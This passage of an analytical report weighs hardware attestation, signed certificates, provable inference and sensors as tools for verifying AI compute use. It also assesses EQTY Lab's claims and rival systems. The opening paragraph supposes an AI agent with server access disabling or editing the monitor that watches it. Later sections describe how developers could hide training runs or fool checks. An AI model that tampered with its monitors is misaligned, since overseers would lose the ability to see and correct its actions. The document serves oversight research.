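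An AI agent that can run commands on a server might find a way to disable or edit a monitor on the same server. Verifiable Runtime, which EQTY Lab announced in March 2026, would move the monitor to an NVIDIA BlueField, a data processing unit that has its own processor and can access the server's memory. The BlueField would inspect the agent's actions, apply fixed rules and AI "guardrail" models, and sign a record with its own keys. The record would also show who authorized each action, which matters when one agent hands work to another.

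EQTY Lab wrote of both a "launch" and a "roadmap to launch". At NVIDIA's conference, it gave a demonstration with OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents, and called the demonstration the "first step" of that roadmap. It presented the BlueField layer as part of the plan and reported no test or customer for it. A TEE normally hides a program's memory from other devices, but the BlueField monitor has to see what the agent is doing. EQTY Lab didn't explain how it would combine the two.

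It also claimed "near-zero cost to the system", on the grounds that BlueField has its own processor. That may be true of the server's main processor, but the customer still has to buy the card and power it. The claim that the system "cryptographically proves" an agent's alignment is too strong. A signed record can prove that a guardrail model approved an action, but the model may have approved it by mistake.

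### Independent tests and named users

None of these announcements cites an independent test of the notary or the gate. NSFOCUS describes the product at length but reports no testing of its own. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, by the security firm CENSUS, evaluates Intel TDX with H100 GPUs on Google's cloud, but it covers the chips and attestation tools underneath EQTY Lab's product, not the product itself. Outsiders can inspect some of EQTY Lab's own code because the company released *eqtylab/integrity* (2026), a library for signing and recording data, under an open-source license.

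Evidence of regular use is also weak. EQTY Lab said in December 2024 that it had delivered Verifiable Compute to its first clients that month, but did not name them. On the same day, Hedera gave the launch date as the first quarter of 2025, and its later case study gives 2026. The case study's date may be a careless error, but the dates would also fit a pilot with a few early clients. NSFOCUS says Hala Systems uses verifiable agents to support European prosecutors in cases related to Ukraine, but gives no details of the deployment. The clearest named deployment is at SCAN, a cloud provider that offers the product to others.

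### Trust in the chips and the life of a signature

Customers who don't want to rely on an AI developer's word must instead trust that Intel and NVIDIA protect their signing keys, that the firmware has no serious flaws and that the reference values are correct. Intel's verification service can check GPU evidence with a local component instead of calling NVIDIA's service, but that component still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that researchers with physical access to machines defeated such protections in 2025, including those of Intel TDX.

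The signatures also have to last, because EQTY Lab promises certificates that an auditor can check years later. Its development kit supports Ed25519, secp256k1 and secp256r1 keys. All three use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break to forge signatures. The kit accepts only secp256r1 for signing whole models, according to EQTY Lab's *Model Signing*. The kit's documentation does not specify which scheme the notary uses.

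The company's open-source library also uses elliptic curves by default but offers SLH-DSA, a newer US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. *We wrote the code, and the code won* (2024), from the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that SLH-DSA relies only on well-studied hash functions. Its signatures are large and slow to make, so it suits occasional messages that need to stay valid for a long time, such as a certificate for a finished training run. It is poorly suited to logging everything an agent does.

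Some old certificates would still be useful if their signature scheme were broken. If somebody learned to forge elliptic-curve signatures in 2030, a certificate hash recorded on the ledger in 2025 would still show that the certificate predated the discovery, provided the ledger's own cryptography had held up. Hedera similarly argues that a timestamp lets a verifier trust chip attestations made before anyone discovered a flaw in the chip. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the flaw existed before researchers announced it and somebody else may have found it first.

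## What the certificates could do for compute governance

Compute governance depends on chips being easier to oversee than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why they are: large training runs need so much equipment and power that outsiders can detect them, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and the number of arithmetic operations used in training is a measurable guide to what a model can do. The EU AI Act already places extra duties on developers who train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁵ operations. But regulators rely on developers' own figures, and Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent way to check them or to confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

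### Four things an overseer may want to verify

The overseer might be a regulator, or a country that has signed an AI treaty with a rival. The table assumes that EQTY Lab's notary works as advertised.

| What the overseer wants to know | What a certificate would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| How a developer divides its computing among uses | Which programs ran in the certified jobs | Whether a job labeled "safety research" really was, and what the other chips did |
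| Whether an undeclared large training run took place | Details of the runs the developer declared | Any run outside the system |
| Which model the developer is serving | That a certified job loaded a model with a known hash | Whether a particular user's request went to that job |
| Where the chips are | The make and model of the chips | Their location, which the chips' attestation does not include |

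Certificates would add the most on the third question. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that cloud companies can probably already tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model), and can measure how much computing each customer uses. But it also finds that they mostly can't check which model a customer ran without looking at confidential code or data. A certificate could give them the model's hash instead. An evaluator who had tested a model could then compare its hash with that of the model in service. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests themselves in TEEs, so that auditors never need to see the model.

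However, the size of the most powerful models, the ones overseers care about most, is a serious obstacle. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held on May 17. According to the report, current TEEs are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or inference with these models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

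### The case for attested records

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that AI treaties may be politically possible only if each side can verify what the other does. If a developer could prove what its chips did without handing over its code and data, an overseer would no longer have to choose between trusting the developer and demanding full access. Attested records could provide this proof only if the hardware resists tampering by its owner, the measured code does what the overseer thinks it does, and the records cover all the relevant computing without revealing trade secrets.

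The first premise is hard to satisfy because TEEs mainly protect a cloud customer from the cloud's staff and software, whereas in compute governance the suspect owns the building and can take the machines apart. *AViD Workshop 2026* judges that attestations from inside a data center controlled by a hostile state are probably not enough on their own. Ansari replies that governance hardware needn't be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. That answer works well for a commercial developer, which has a lot to lose if inspectors find a broken seal, but less well for a state, which might extract a chip's signing key before inspectors seal the chip in.

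The overseer also has to review and understand whatever software the chip measured, and researchers change their training code all the time. Even an overseer who understands the code perfectly may not be able to tell what a job was for, since the same program can write answers for customers or training data for the next model. A partial solution is to review only a small monitoring program that stays the same from job to job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that developers declare, in a fixed format, whether each job is training or inference and where in memory the weights will be. Because only training changes the weights, a monitor that hashed them before and after the job could catch a crude false declaration, but auditors would still have to judge the job's purpose.

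A hash hides a file's contents, but the certificates could still expose trade secrets, because a rival could infer a lot about a developer's plans from the number, size and timing of its runs. Anyone with an identical file could also match it to the hash and confirm that the developer used it. The developer could limit this by showing the detailed records only to an inspector and posting one hash a month to the ledger, or by reporting only totals. With only totals, the overseer would see less and would have to trust the program that added them up, though that program could itself run in a TEE.

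### Completeness: the runs nobody recorded

Completeness, meaning that the records cover all the relevant computing, is the hardest premise to meet. A company that buys certificates wants to show its good runs, but an overseer worries about the runs that were never recorded. Even ten thousand valid certificates provide almost no evidence about whether there was another run without one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats checking that nobody has deleted or hidden a certificate as a separate task.

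*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the example of a 10% limit on the share of a developer's computing used for AI research and development. Suppose a developer with a cluster of 1,000 GPUs has promised to keep to this limit, and 800 of the GPUs report over 90 days. Their certificates are all genuine and show that they spent exactly 10% of their time on research and development, the equivalent of 80 GPUs. The true share for the cluster could be anywhere from 8%, if the other 200 GPUs did no research and development, to 28%, if they did nothing else, so the certificates aren't enough to establish whether the developer kept its promise.

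How much this matters depends on the size of the cluster. Over the 90 days, the 200 non-reporting GPUs could run for 432,000 GPU-hours. If each performs 400 trillion operations per second, a reasonable rate for an H100 in training, they could do about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 6% of the EU threshold. In a cluster 100 times as large, there would be 20,000 non-reporting GPUs, which could pass the threshold in about two weeks. A regulator might accept 80% reporting from a university, but that would be too low for a leading AI company.

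The missing certificates may have an innocent explanation, since some GPUs may be broken and others too old to produce the attestations that Verifiable Compute needs. The overseer also needs purchase records or a visit to find out that the cluster has 1,000 GPUs. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 200 busy ones would add some 140 kilowatts before cooling, and electricity meters could disprove a claim that they were switched off. But Ansari points out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation, and that nobody has published error rates for detecting training this way.

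The certificates can also leave gaps in time, because a GPU might produce a certificate for one job and then run another without one. If each certificate contained the hash of the previous one, an auditor would notice if a certificate were deleted from the middle of the series, but not if a job had never received one.

The best reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that any GPU-hour it can't account for counts as a violation. Certificates would then let inspectors concentrate on 200 GPUs instead of 1,000. Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined another approach at the AViD workshop, in which machines prove what is in their memory, or that they have erased it, as a basis for showing what a data center is doing. Neither approach would find a second cluster in another building, but Ansari mentions infrared sensing, which can pick up the heat of an undeclared data center.

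### FlashProve and other proofs of inference

Proofs of inference, the mathematical alternative to attestation, now need much less computation than they used to. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve on November 2. The provider publishes a hash-like commitment to its model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply without revealing the weights.

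The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, and a user can check the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve uses about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

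These figures suggest that EQTY Lab's claimed speedup of 400,000 times over "conventional methods" is out of date. If Verifiable Compute really adds 10% to the cost of a job, the same job with FlashProve costs roughly 65 to 85 times as much. Spot checks could shrink the difference further. A provider that proved one reply in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9.5% to its GPU time. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of a million replies, and an overseer picked 1,000 of the million at random after they were sent, the provider should expect to fail about ten checks.

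FlashProve's users have to trust its cryptography and its code. According to Pogorelec, the team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running program match. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, reports that a FlashProve proof covers only one token of a reply by default. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply. They take 41 to 50 times as long as inference and cost 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But they leak information about the weights, so they suit only models whose weights are already public.

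Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, whereas providers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. According to Solberg, the most likely next token differed between FlashProve's version and the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest provider may therefore be unable to prove a reply it gave. Song's own system checks random samples of the computation that the provider actually ran, but at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

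Anthropic hopes that such proofs will help verify "pacing" rules, which would deliberately slow AI development. The proofs would help only for the replies that somebody checks. A proof that a reply came from an approved model doesn't show whether other chips are being used for a training run. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) therefore includes measures to account for undeclared computing among the requirements for a pause on training.

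### Recomputation, sensors and audits

The AViD workshop also covered recomputation, in which a checker reruns a sample of requests and compares the outputs. Rerunning 1% of the requests takes about 1% more computing. The checker needs the weights, or a secure place to run them that both sides trust. Outputs can also differ without any cheating, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order. Roy Rinberg, who also worked on FlashProve, presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

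*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes combining recomputation with taps on the data center's network. The developer commits to a record of the traffic, and the verifier later picks random parts of it to check in a secure environment. The taps do more for completeness than certificates do, because they can catch traffic the developer didn't declare. The two sides would have to trust only some simple analog components, which both could inspect, but somebody would have to install taps on every relevant connection.

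Physical sensors measure power use and other signs of activity from outside the chips. The overseer has to trust the sensors and their placement, but not Intel's or NVIDIA's keys. The readings are rough, which *AViD Workshop 2026* counts as an advantage when the parties worry about exposing secrets. Ansari describes one line of research in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip-activity data. Nobody has systematically tested this method against a developer who tries to disguise a run. The workshop report gives no prices for sensors or recomputation.

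Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, proposes a less technical approach in which AI companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and outside customers. Independent auditors, ideally with government support, would verify the figures. They would have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the company's account and that there is no hidden computing elsewhere. EQTY Lab's certificates could help with the first task but would do little for the second. The public would have to trust the auditors, and the main burdens would probably be the auditors' time and the access companies would have to give them.

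### Lucid Computing and location

Lucid Computing, a startup of about fifteen people, is closer to a direct competitor. It raised $13 million in a round that closed on November 4, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Its "AI Passport" is a signed receipt that identifies the model, the policy checks and the machine. Like Verifiable Compute, it relies on Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Lucid also keeps a registry of enrolled chips and verifies their location with a network of "landmark" computers.

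Such networks usually work by timing. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a landmark's challenge within one millisecond must be within about 100 kilometers of it. A chip can delay its answer to seem farther away but can't seem closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy think tank IAPS, estimates that such a scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), a talk partly about chip smuggling, US congressman Bill Foster called for chips that can prove their location.

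Timing works only if the right chip responds. An owner who extracted the chip's key could leave the key near the landmark and move the chip abroad, so Lucid's *Confidential Computing & TEEs* overstates the case in claiming that "hardware proves execution location". Customers have to trust the landmarks and Lucid's registry as well as the chip makers. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each GPU by its physical quirks instead of its key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests.

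Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes independent testing, in which a government-funded institute would attack the system using a test plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and would publish the results even if they were bad. The targets include detecting an unauthorized move of GPUs. But Nexithon Technologies reports that the system can attest only enrolled chips, and that Lucid's researchers acknowledge it can't find a secret cluster.

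### EQTY Lab's own aims and record

EQTY Lab sells Verifiable Compute mainly for two other purposes. One is compliance, where a company wants to show customers, auditors or regulators that a particular system followed the rules. The other is "sovereign AI", where a country runs AI on infrastructure it controls. The government usually knows how many GPUs it has and wants to check its own staff and contractors. Completeness is much easier to establish there than when a government oversees a company or a rival country that may be hiding machines.

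No compute governance researcher or government appears to have cited, tested or adopted the product for overseeing AI developers. EQTY Lab presented it to an AI safety audience in a 2025 talk by Tina Morrison, which FAR.AI published. *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed TEEs at some length and listed Lucid among the organizations hiring people to build verification prototypes, but did not mention EQTY Lab.

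The strongest claim of government involvement comes from Hedera, a business partner of EQTY Lab. Hedera wrote in December 2024 that EQTY Lab had worked with "a dozen government agencies" in Europe, the Middle East and Africa to develop Verifiable Compute, and that authorities in the United Arab Emirates had supported the research since June 2023 through the ClimateGPT project. Hedera didn't name any of the agencies. Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show that any agency has used the product to inspect an AI developer.
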